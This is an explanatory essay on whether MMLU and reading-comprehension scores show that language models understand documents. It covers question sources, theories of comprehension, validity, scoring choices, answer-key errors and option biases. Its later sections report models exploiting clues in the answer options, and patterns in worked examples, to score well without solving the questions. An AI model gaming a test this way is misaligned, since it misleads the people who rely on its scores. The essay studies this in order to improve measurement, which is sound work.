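# Do Scores on MMLU and Reading-Comprehension Tests Show That a Language Model Understands a Text?

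## What MMLU asks and what understanding a text involves

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people now ask them for summaries of reports, contracts and consultation papers. Researchers and companies compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. Reading-comprehension tests are a separate group of benchmarks in which the model answers questions from a passage it is given.

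Models now score very highly on MMLU and on many reading-comprehension tests. Whether those scores show that a model understands what it reads matters to, say, an official who has a ninety-page policy paper and one free afternoon to decide whether to act on a model's two-page summary. If the scores are good evidence of understanding, the official can rely on the summary. If they are mostly evidence of wide general knowledge, they are little help in judging whether the summary has kept the paper's conditions and reservations. This section examines the test questions and then what "understanding a text" could reasonably mean.

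### The questions in MMLU

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues set out to measure how much knowledge models had picked up from their training text. Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. Some are practice questions for the US medical licensing exam or the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use for admissions. Others come from undergraduate courses or material for readers of Oxford University Press books. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, each with at least 100 test questions.

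Many of the questions call for recall. To answer one anatomy item, a test-taker must remember or guess which of the embryo's pharyngeal arches (ridges of tissue in the neck region) give rise to the hyoid bone. A college biology item requires a calculation. In it, one person in 400 has a cancer that comes from carrying two copies of a recessive gene variant, and the test-taker must find the share of people who carry the variant but are not expected to develop the cancer. This requires knowing the Hardy–Weinberg rule that if the variant has frequency q, then a share q² of people have two copies and 2q(1 − q) have one. Here q² = 1/400, so q = 1/20, and the answer is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20 = 38/400. Neither item includes any text beyond the question and its answer options.

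How much of MMLU tests recall and how much tests reasoning is a matter of judgement. Epoch AI's *MMLU*, a short description by a research group that tracks AI progress, mentions recall of facts, application of definitions and "light reasoning". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, names Logical Fallacies, Management and Philosophy as subjects where a stored definition is often enough; its example depends on knowing what an appeal to ignorance is. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) uses 33 of the 57 subjects as a set of knowledge questions and leaves out the others because they involve reasoning or are hard to classify. That sorting is rough, since it puts European and US history under knowledge although questions in those subjects can come with a historical document to interpret.

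The first MMLU scores give a reason for caution. Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, got 34.5% right, while guessing would yield 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. They used the 95th percentile of real test-takers where an exam board's figures existed (about 87% for the medical licensing exam) and made "an educated guess" where they did not, so no group of experts obtained this score by taking the test. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%, and the smaller versions did no better than chance.

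GPT-3 therefore beat the non-specialists by more than nine points, but hardly anyone would have trusted it over them to read a letter from the tax office. It could complete a sentence listing the order of arithmetic operations, yet it gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. When asked how many chromosomes human body cells have, it chose 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that many of its other confident errors were also correct answers to slightly different questions. A model that made this kind of mistake fairly often would be unreliable for reading documents, but it could still outscore the public on MMLU because most people know little about subjects such as anatomy.

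### How much of it supplies something to read

Part of MMLU does involve reading a passage. The sample questions for high school European, US and world history each open with an excerpt from a historical source. The European example uses the Act of Supremacy of 1534 and asks what Parliament wished to argue the Act would do. A careful reader can answer from the excerpt alone. One option is that the Act would give the king a new position of authority, but the excerpt describes him as already head of the Church. Another is that it would exclude his heirs, but the excerpt names them. A third concerns Calvinism, which the excerpt does not mention. The remaining option, that the Act would end corruption in the Church, matches the phrases about repressing errors and abuses. This is a decent test of close reading, because anyone who relies on the popular version of the story will get it wrong.

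The US history example, by contrast, opens with a paragraph by Thomas Paine from 1776 on government as a necessary evil, then asks which response to a rebellion the Anti-Federalists condemned most. Two of the four rebellions in the answer choices, Shays's and the Whiskey Rebellion, took place after Paine wrote. The test-taker can't find the answer in the paragraph, however closely they read it. So even when an MMLU question includes a document, answering it may not require reading the document.

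The share of such questions is small. EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for software that runs the benchmark, lists the number of items in each subject of the test set, the portion that counts towards the score. The three history subjects have 165, 204 and 237 items, a total of 606 out of 14,042. This total excludes professional law and professional medicine, whose items often describe a short scenario, such as a man firing a gun through a neighbour's window or a patient arriving with leg pain.

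| Part of the test set | Items | Share | What usually comes with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three school history subjects | 606 | 4.3% | An excerpt from a historical source |
| Professional law and professional medicine | 1,806 | 12.9% | A scenario of a few sentences |
| The other 52 subjects | 11,630 | 82.8% | Little or nothing beyond the options |

The 4.3% figure is an estimate that assumes every history item has an excerpt. The share is lower if some items lack one, and slightly higher if an item in another subject has one. The excerpts are also short. The average European history prompt in EvalScope is 13,421 characters, the longest of any subject, but it includes five worked examples as well as the question, so each item is roughly 2,200 characters, well under a page of print.

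The law and medicine scenarios do demand attention to detail. In the shooting example, it matters that the man aimed at the ceiling and meant only to cause damage. But the test-taker must already know the rule that decides the case, which is what state of mind the law requires for murder, because the scenario doesn't include it. With a policy paper, nearly the reverse is true, because what the official wants to know is in the document, and the model's own information about the subject may be out of date or differ from what the paper contains.

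### Two things "text understanding" can mean

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguished MMLU from benchmarks "focused on linguistic understanding in the form of reading comprehension" and described its subjects as going far beyond that. Yet in the same paper they said they were measuring "real-world *text* understanding" and evaluating the breadth and depth of a model's text understanding. Their next sentence resolves the apparent inconsistency by explaining that models have trained on the internet and that the test reveals how well the models extract useful knowledge from it.

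MMLU tests a model's understanding of its training text. A model that scores well has absorbed a great deal from the millions of pages it was trained on. This is a real achievement, and one could fairly call it understanding in the sense that a well-read person understands economics. Understanding a new document is different. The word "understanding" in the benchmark's name can refer to both, and I suspect much of the imprecise talk about MMLU and reading starts there.

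Top MMLU scores now have little room to rise. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts leading models at or above the human level on MMLU and still calls the benchmark widely cited. In 2024, researchers released a harder version, MMLU-Pro, with over 12,000 questions and ten options each, and accuracy typically fell by 16% to 33%. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led MMLU-Pro with 91.2%, and the fifteen best models all scored 87% or more. When OpenAI launched a stronger model in September 2026, the results tables in *GPT-6 Astra* did not include MMLU or MMLU-Pro. Their academic results came from newer tests, such as graduate-level science questions (96.0%) and research mathematics (97.6%).

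A test on which all the leading models do well can no longer distinguish between them, and part of the gap between their scores and 100% is error in the answer key. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group that studies AI evaluation, regards a benchmark that models have maxed out and that also has known validity problems as the worst case, because people then believe the question of capability is settled. MMLU comes fairly close to settling that question for breadth of academic knowledge, but even a score of 100% could not settle it for reading.

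### What a reader has to be able to do

The psychologists Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, admit that the everyday concept of comprehension is fuzzy. They describe it in levels for convenience and do not treat the levels as separate compartments of the mind. The first is the wording, meaning the words and phrases on the page. According to Graesser and Zwaan, readers usually remember the wording only for the clause they are reading. The next level, the textbase, is the meaning the text expresses, which consists of its propositions, the links between them, and the larger topics they fall under. The situation model is a mental model of what the text describes, and the reader has to combine the text with prior knowledge to build it.

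Kintsch and Rawson's example is a passage on the heart, in which blood flows down from the atria to the ventricles through valves that open in one direction, like trapdoors. Someone with a correct textbase can repeat this and say that it is about valves. But without a picture of how the chambers are arranged, that person cannot make correct inferences about how the heart works, such as what a leaking valve would do. Kintsch and Rawson conclude that such a reader does not really understand the text. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) report that many researchers in their field equate comprehension with building a coherent situation model.

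An invented sentence from a policy paper shows why the levels matter for summaries: "Councils may bid for the fund from April, subject to Treasury approval." Anyone can copy the wording. A reader with the textbase can report that councils may bid, from April, on one condition. A reader with the situation model also understands that no council has any money yet, that a council which counts on the grant in its March budget is taking a risk, and that the sentence doesn't give the size of the fund. The summary "Councils will receive funding from April" shares most of its vocabulary with the original but gets the situation wrong, because a council that bids may receive nothing.

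For the official's purposes, understanding a text can mean being able to say what it states and how strongly, what follows from it and what it leaves unsaid, and being able to use this to answer new questions. This working definition is demanding, but it leaves out much that a literary critic would want, and it is not a claim about what goes on inside the reader.

Nobody can build a situation model without prior knowledge, so the knowledge that MMLU measures is part of what good reading requires. A language model ignorant of public finance, for example, would probably understand a budget paper poorly. To that extent, a high MMLU score is relevant evidence of understanding. But a model that knows how a type of fund usually works may also give a plausible account of a particular fund without having taken in the conditions the document sets out. Its answers will reveal this only if the document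 departs from what is usual.

### Deciding what to test before testing it

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, argued that the makers of reading tests had mostly looked for difficult questions, when they should first have worked out what content a system needs to grasp for a given use. The paper compares this to training as a sprinter by picking whichever gym exercises look hard, which may strengthen some of the right muscles, but only by luck.

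Dunietz and colleagues propose a "template of understanding", a list of question types that a tester fills in for each text. For short stories they chose four: where things are, what happens when, how events cause one another, and what motivates the characters. In their example, a dog called Rover runs out into the rain, barks, and runs back in. A full record of understanding includes the facts that it is still raining at the end, and that Rover came in because being inside keeps rain off and most dogs prefer to stay dry. People find these facts too obvious to ask about, so Dunietz and colleagues think that questions people write for other people can miss whole areas that humans take for granted and machines may lack.

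They made the point about other benchmarks a few months before MMLU appeared, but it also applies to MMLU because its questions come largely from exams for humans. Someone who writes a medical exam assumes that candidates can follow a paragraph of English and tests what they know about thyroids.

The proposal has limits, which Dunietz and colleagues mostly concede. The template sets a minimum for understanding and leaves out, among other things, a story's message. They did not claim to have solved the problem of scoring the answers. Their pilot experiment found that the systems of 2020 fell well short of understanding stories, but this result is no guide to current systems. The four question types suit stories, and a template for policy papers would need different entries, perhaps who must do what, by when, under which conditions, on what evidence and with what degree of confidence. Test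 designers could still follow the same order, specifying the content to be understood before writing the questions.

### Whether doing it is enough

So far understanding has been a matter of what a reader can do. Some philosophers and linguists reject that starting point.

*Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (2020), a dissertation on machine reading, holds that a machine's answers about a passage show how much of it the machine understands, and that counting the correct ones lets us compare machines. The case for this view is that people judge each other the same way. A teacher knows a pupil's mind only through what the pupil says, writes and does. If some inner ingredient never affected any answer, it is hard to see why someone who needs a summary should care about it.

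John Searle's 1980 essay "Minds, Brains, and Programs" is the classic reply, and its first target was software that answered questions about short stories. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another. By following the rules, the person answers written questions as well as a native speaker would. The person still understands no Chinese, and Searle argued that a computer has nothing the person lacks. Critics answered that the whole system of person, rulebook and room understands Chinese. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rulebook and still not understand the language.

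In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the forms of language cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns things outside language. They picture an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns the patterns of their messages well enough to pass for one of them. When the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

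Searle would deny understanding even to a machine with flawless answers, so no benchmark result could count against his position. Bender and Koller's octopus, however, fails in a way that an outsider can observe, and their argument gives reason to expect models to struggle in unfamiliar situations. Their premise that the system learns from text alone fits current systems less well than those of 2020, since developers now also train leading models on images and human feedback.

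The official can leave Searle's question open, because a summary that keeps every condition and reservation is useful whether or not anything in the machine deserves to be called "understanding". But if performance is what counts, a test still has to measure performance at reading documents, over a fair range of documents and questions. An anatomy quiz does not measure that.

### Construct validity

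Psychologists ran into this problem long ago with tests of personality and other things that nobody can observe directly. They say a good test needs construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this term to language models and defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what one wants to measure. A benchmark is always a proxy for the real object of interest. Its validity depends on the claim that the score is used to support, so the same MMLU result can be good evidence that a model knows a lot and poor evidence that it reads well.

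A test can look like it measures understanding, especially when its name includes "language understanding," as MMLU's does, but there are several other things to check.

A test has content validity if its tasks represent all the important aspects of the ability it is meant to measure. As a test of reading, MMLU does badly on this criterion, since about 4% of its items include source excerpts and none include long documents. This is partly because its makers used questions that were freely available. Bean and colleagues call this convenience sampling and found that over a quarter of the benchmarks they reviewed used it at least in part. They give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on the exam is a poor guide to how well the model handles large numbers.

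Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other tests of the same ability. Suppose one team builds a reading test from news articles and another builds one from contracts. If both tests measure reading, models that do well on the first should tend to do well on the second. Kintsch and Rawson similarly advise judging human readers' comprehension only on converging evidence from several measures.

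Discriminant validity, the other half of that requirement, means that a test should not track abilities it is not supposed to measure. If models' scores on a reading test rose and fell with their scores on a trivia quiz, one might wonder whether the passages affected the answers. This is a concern with language models because their training data may have covered the subject of a passage many times.

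A reading score has predictive validity if it predicts later performance, for example if models that score higher make fewer mistakes when they summarise next month's policy papers. Stanford HAI warns that models with strong benchmark results are not always useful in practice, even when the scores are technically sound.

Evidence of any of these kinds is patchy. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it measured. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, the comparison that someone with a document to summarise would most want.

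## How multiple-choice answers become a score

Whoever runs MMLU has to word the prompt, decide whether to include worked examples, and choose how to turn the model's output into a letter. Each of these decisions can change the same model's score.

### From a question to a letter

One mathematics question in MMLU asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer is 76, because the list includes both 25 and 100. Subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75, which is one too few.

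In the original method, Hendrycks and colleagues began the prompt with the line "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about" and the name of the subject. They added up to five worked examples, each with its correct letter, then the test question and its options, and ended with the word "Answer:". They then compared the model's probabilities for four possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), A, B, C and D, and took the most probable as its answer.

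Suppose a model gives B a probability of 40% and A 35%. The scoring program compares B with the answer key, finds a match and records one point. It would record the same point if B had 99%, and none if A were slightly more probable than B. The point does not show whether the model counted, remembered a similar puzzle or favoured B for no good reason.

The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% with five worked examples and about 37.7% without them. Five examples can teach very little law or anatomy, so much of that six-point gain probably came from showing the model what kind of answer to give.

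The last step is averaging, which can give equal weight to every question or to every subject. The two averages can differ because some subjects have far more questions than others. Professional law has 1,534 of the 14,042 questions in the released test set, while abstract algebra has 100. A model that gets 50% in law and 90% in every other subject scores 85.6% if questions are weighted equally and 89.3% if subjects are.

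### Letting the model reason first

The original method reads the answer at the first token, so the model can't write out its reasoning first. This suits questions that test recall, such as one about the hyoid bone, better than questions that require working, such as one about probability. Testers now often let the model write out its reasoning and then extract the letter of its answer. Some use a program that searches for phrases such as "the correct answer is B". Others use a second language model trained to identify the final answer in a response.

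*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 5,700 MMLU questions, using four prompt styles and eight small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the models and the average for all eight.

| Model | Worked examples, most probable letter | Reasoning, phrase search | Reasoning, extractor model |
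|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.0 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0 | 70.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.5 | 37.7 | 43.7 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 47.3 | 45.2 | 46.7 |
| Average of eight | 60.5 | 57.6 | 60.3 |

The averages differ by only three points, but Llama 2's scores vary by almost twelve. It scores higher than SmolLM2 under the first method and 7.5 points lower under the second. The last two columns score the same responses, so Llama 2's six-point difference between them comes entirely from how the answer letter was found.

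Reasoning helped mainly in science and mathematics. With the extractor model, average accuracy in those subjects was 47.2% when models reasoned and 43.6% when the prompt asked for only a letter. In the humanities it was 55.0% either way. A rise in an MMLU score after a switch to reasoning may therefore reflect better calculation much more than better reading.

Four human annotators also read 1,000 responses and found that 58 contained no valid answer. One model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then gave "Answer: B. Africa", although Europe was option A. Extractor models usually miss such contradictions, which a person can see. Molfese and colleagues tested two extractors on a set of 1,000 contradictory responses, and the better one marked 1.9% of them as invalid and assigned a letter to the rest.

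These were weak models even in 2025, and Molfese and colleagues cut their responses off at 512 tokens, which caused 15 of the 58 invalid answers. Stronger models follow formatting instructions more reliably, so extraction errors should be a smaller problem for the leading models of 2026. It still matters whether a model gives a letter immediately or reasons first, and a published score is hard to interpret if you don't know which it did.

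### Positions and labels

A model may also favour an option because of its position or its letter. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) separated these effects by shuffling both the order of the options and their labels. Small models favoured the label A, possibly because English sentences often begin with "A". When the labels included both A and I, the models favoured I instead. When the labels were letters of similar frequency, the label preference weakened somewhat, but the models relied more on position.

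Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, took this further with NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions that have no real answer. Each question is a string of random words with four options, also random words, and they marked one option as correct at random. A model should therefore score about 25%. They tested 13 open models, each time moving the "correct" option to one fixed position in the test questions and in the five worked examples.

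With ordinary letters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 95.4%, and no model averaged below 40%. The models were using a pattern in the worked examples, where the answer was always the same letter, such as C, and some responses referred to those answers openly. Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen option, which a program matched to the list by similarity of meaning. Most models fell to between 27% and 39%, though gpt-oss-20b scored 54%.

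This shows that a model can score highly on questions with no content, but the experiment put every correct answer at C, which a normal benchmark doesn't do. The control condition is also unclear. The paper's text gives accuracy with the answers in their original order as around 25%, but its results table lists 34% to 99%. No strategy could get 99% on truly random answers, so if the table is right, the control runs contained a clue too.

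The results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are closer to ordinary testing because Nowak and colleagues moved only the answers in the test questions and left the worked examples unchanged. Depending on the model, the gap between the best and worst arrangements was 3 to 12 points with letters and 3 to 8 points with dashes. However, gpt-oss-20b scored nine points lower on average with dashes than with letters.

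Answer position affects accuracy most when a model is uncertain. Moving the answers changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 0.4 points on grade-school science, where it already scored above 97%, but by 9.4 points on the ten-option MMLU-Pro. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 58.5% on MMLU-Pro in the original order but averaged 43.2% over all the arrangements, while the stronger Qwen3-30B stayed at about 74.5%.

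### Errors in the answer key

All of this assumes that the answer key is right. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Molfese and colleagues used the resulting 5,700 annotated questions, called MMLU-Redux, for their comparison.

The annotators asked, in order, whether each question was clear and complete, whether its options were clear, how many options were correct, and whether the correct one matched the key. They looked for the question's original source and, if they couldn't find it, consulted textbooks, government websites and similar authorities. Gema and colleagues weighted each subject by its size and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions checked.

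| Type of error | Estimated share of MMLU | Virology questions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear or incomplete question | 2.47% | 14 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 2 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 4 |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% | 4 |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% | 33 |
| Any error | 6.49% | 57 |

One faulty question, in econometrics, refers back to "equation 16", which appears nowhere in the question. In a college chemistry question, a copying error turned part of the question into option A and cut off the real option D. In a logic question, the answer key marks one formula correct and another wrong, though they differ only by a pair of redundant brackets.

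Virology is notorious for its errors, but it has only 166 questions, so errors in professional law distort the overall score more. Annotators found errors in 18 of the 100 professional law questions they sampled, which suggests about 276 flawed questions in the whole subject, or roughly 30% of all the flawed questions in MMLU. They found fewer errors in the school history subjects, which contain the source excerpts, with none in US history, one in world history and nine in European history.

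Some of these verdicts are debatable. Three annotators judged the same items in five error-prone subjects, and their agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. But a rough error rate is enough to show what happens to test scores near the maximum.

If 6% of the answer keys were wrong, a model that always found the true answer would score 94%, because the scoring program would mark it wrong on those questions. In virology, with 33 wrong keys in 100, it could not score above 67%. A model could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key, either by luck or because it had seen the key in training.

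The 6% in this calculation is close to the rate for all types of error, but only 1.42% of MMLU questions have a plainly wrong key. On a question with two correct options, a perfect reader would match the key about half the time, and on one with no correct option, about a quarter of the time. Together with the wrong keys, these questions would lower the reader's score by about 2.7 points. Unclear questions could lower it by up to 2.9 more. A realistic ceiling for MMLU is therefore between 94% and 97%.

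Wrong answer keys also make good models look more alike. Suppose one model actually gets 1% of questions wrong and another gets 4% wrong, four times as many. If 6% of the keys are wrong, the models' recorded error rates would be about 6.9% and 9.7%, a ratio of only 1.4. Most of the better model's recorded errors would be correct answers marked wrong.

Gema and colleagues found that removing flawed questions changed the ranking of models. In virology, the largest Llama 3.1 went from 16th to joint first. However, the first ranking covers more models than the second, which has only ten. The second is also based on just 43 questions, so joint first (93%) and eighth place (88%) are two questions apart. The answer key does contain errors, but the change in ranking is weak evidence about which model is better at virology.

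### Badly written questions

A question can be poor even if its key is correct. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that uses language models to check for questions that appear online, options that give the answer away, and breaches of 19 rules that educators use when they write exams. The rules cover problems such as ambiguous wording, implausible wrong options and grammar that fits only one option. Balepur and colleagues ran it on samples from 12 benchmarks.

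The average MMLU question broke two or three of the 19 rules. HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses how an everyday description continues, did far worse, and every sampled question broke at least two. Benchmarks taken from student exams, such as MMLU, generally had fewer writing errors than those written by online workers or by software.

Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 77% on the MMLU questions that broke two or more rules and 83% on the rest. Some of that gap may be due to subject or difficulty, since nobody compared well-written and badly written versions of the same questions. Still, flaws in a test can lower a score as well as inflate it. Across all 12 benchmarks, leaving out the questions that broke two or more rules moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth.

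Revising a benchmark to fix its faults can introduce new ones. MMLU-Pro includes extra options that a language model wrote to be wrong, but some of them are correct. For example, one question asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The answer key gives "zero", but one of the added options is "does not change", which means the same thing. BenchMarker flagged 22% of the sampled MMLU-Pro questions as having a correct option marked wrong, compared with 10% for MMLU.

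That 22% is probably too high. If that many questions had a second correct option, a perfect reader who picked between the two at random would score about 89%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has scored 91.2%. In the toolkit's own validation on questions from AI benchmarks, the best language-model judge of writing errors agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, and even a judge that never reported an error would have agreed 74% of the time. The audit is useful for finding suspect questions and comparing benchmarks, but its percentages are rough.

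### Guessing and sampling error

The standard correction for guessing assumes that a model knows some share s of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. With k options, its accuracy A is then s + (1 − s)/k. Solving for s gives

s = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Corrected for guessing, a score of 90% on four-option questions becomes (0.90 − 0.25)/0.75, or 86.7%. The correction is larger for low scores, and GPT-3's 43.9% becomes 25.2%. It never changes the order of models on the same test, but it helps when comparing tests with different numbers of options.

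However, assuming blind guessing can overstate how many answers the model knows. If the model can always rule out two of the four options when it doesn't know the answer, it will guess right half the time. If it scores 90%, then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.90, and it knows only 80% of the answers. The score is the same in both cases, so the 86.7% estimate depends on the assumption that the model guesses blindly.

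A score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a score of 90%, the interval is ±0.5 percentage points on the 14,079 test questions that Hendrycks and colleagues reported, and ±5.9 points on a subject with 100 questions.

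So MMLU can measure fairly small differences between models overall, but mostly not within individual subjects. If two models score 90% and 95% on a 100-question subject, the uncertainty in the 5-point gap is about ±7.3 points if the scores are treated as independent. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because both tend to find the same questions hard. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty falls to ±5.3 points, which is still larger than the gap. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software package for such calculations, reanalysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

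The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. It would be just as narrow if the answer key were wrong for every virology question, or if a different method of extracting the model's answers would have raised the score by six points.

Reading-comprehension tests often include several questions about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten questions on one passage carry less information than ten questions on ten passages. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without accounting for shared passages. Accounting for them roughly tripled the standard error on one test, DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, but raised it by only about 10% on another, RACE-H.

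## Picking the right option without solving the question

A model that doesn't know an answer rarely has to guess blindly, because the options contain information. It can often use that information to pick the right option without solving the question as its author intended.

### What the options give away

One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Nine of the ten options are numbers with the unit J/K, and the correct one is a bare "0". Someone who has never heard of entropy could pick it as the odd one out. In a biology question, nine options list three cell components each, while the correct one lists six. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language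 Model Evaluation*, found both questions among those a small model got right from the options alone.

Other methods take more skill. A test-taker can work backwards from the options. The equation 3ˣ + 4ˣ = 25 is awkward to solve by algebra, but anyone offered 1, 2, 3 and 4 can try each value and find that 2 fits. A test-taker who knows a little about the subject can eliminate options that are plainly false. A test-taker can even guess a hidden question. Someone who sees only a list of pharyngeal arches might guess that the question is about the hyoid bone and answer accordingly.

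A test-taker can notice that an answer option is missing a unit without knowing the subject, but needs to know some embryology to rule out a false statement about embryos. Much of the disagreement over multiple-choice scores is about which of these methods models use.

### Tests that hide the question

A choices-only test shows a model the options but not the question. If the options contained no clues to the answer, the model could do no better than the majority baseline, the score from always choosing the letter that is most often correct.

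*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) reports results from this test for four open models, including Llama 2 70B, on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was 33 points, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have been enough to tell them apart.

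The researchers then looked for explanations. To check for memorised answers, they showed models the question with four blank options, or with the correct answer in all four places. A model that had memorised the correct letter could still give it, but accuracy rose above the baseline only once, and barely. On ARC and MMLU, models did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four, so comparing the options apparently helped. The researchers also had Llama 2 guess the missing question and then answer it. In 50 ARC cases where this led to the correct option, 43 of the guessed questions had an answer among the options, and 18 of those 43 meant the same as the original.

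These models are now very old, but newer ones can infer more from the options. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight different orders, and removed the questions it got right five or more times. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, also given only the options. Some models score above chance by favouring one position, but after subtracting this effect, Ovcharov still found an excess of 26.5 points for GPT-5.6 and 24.0 for Gemini.

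The options in this exam are complete legal statements. For example, one question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of its options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code will recognise the first as the code's wording. When Ovcharov ran the same check on LEXam, another set of law questions, models scored at chance. LEXam's options take the form "i and iii", which means nothing without the numbered statements in the question.

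Models might have memorized the Ukrainian exam, which has been public since 2024. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini nearly reproduced the wording in 8.6% of cases, but when shown only the choices, it did no better on those questions than on others. GPT-5.6 scored about 96% on a sample of the filtered questions when shown the full questions, so the question text still contributed a great deal.

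A model can also learn what distinguishes correct options from wrong ones in a particular benchmark. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it the same way on new items. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Corrected for guessing, these scores are about 19% and 34%. The model-written wrong options in MMLU-Pro therefore made the correct one easier for a trained model to detect. Without that training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro. The 41% shows how much information the options contain, but an ordinary model may use much less of it.

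### Scores with and without options

A choices-only score doesn't measure how much the options help a model that also sees the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown measured this in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026). They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and sets of mathematics problems. Eleven were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, including OpenAI's o3 and several versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. The other 16 included GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

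| What the model sees | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Options only | Reasons, then picks an option |
| Question and options together | Reasons, then picks an option |
| Question only | Reasons, then answers in free text |
| Question first, options afterwards | Reasons about the question, then picks a letter without reasoning further |

They also ran versions in which "none of the above" replaced one of the options. For the free-text comparison, they kept only questions that made sense without options and had answers a program could check.

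To express how much a model gained from the options, they defined exploitation as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k,

where A_MC is accuracy with the question and options together, A_FT is accuracy in free text, and k is the number of options. Suppose a model scores 85% with four options and 70% without. Then E = (0.85 − 0.25) − 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60 − 0.525 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points.

A model that knows 70% of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest should score 0.70 + 0.30/4, or 77.5%. The model actually scored 85%, and the extra 7.5 points are E. Blind guessing therefore explains only half of the 15-point gap between the two formats, and the other half needs a different explanation.

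Raman and colleagues found much larger gaps. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and reasoning models gained even more. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options. OpenAI's o3 had a smaller gap because it already scored 77.3% in free text. If every question had four options, o3's E could not have exceeded 17 points, even with a perfect multiple-choice score. E is therefore a poor way to rank models of very different strength. This limit on models with high free-text scores is partly why the highest values of E came from small reasoning models.

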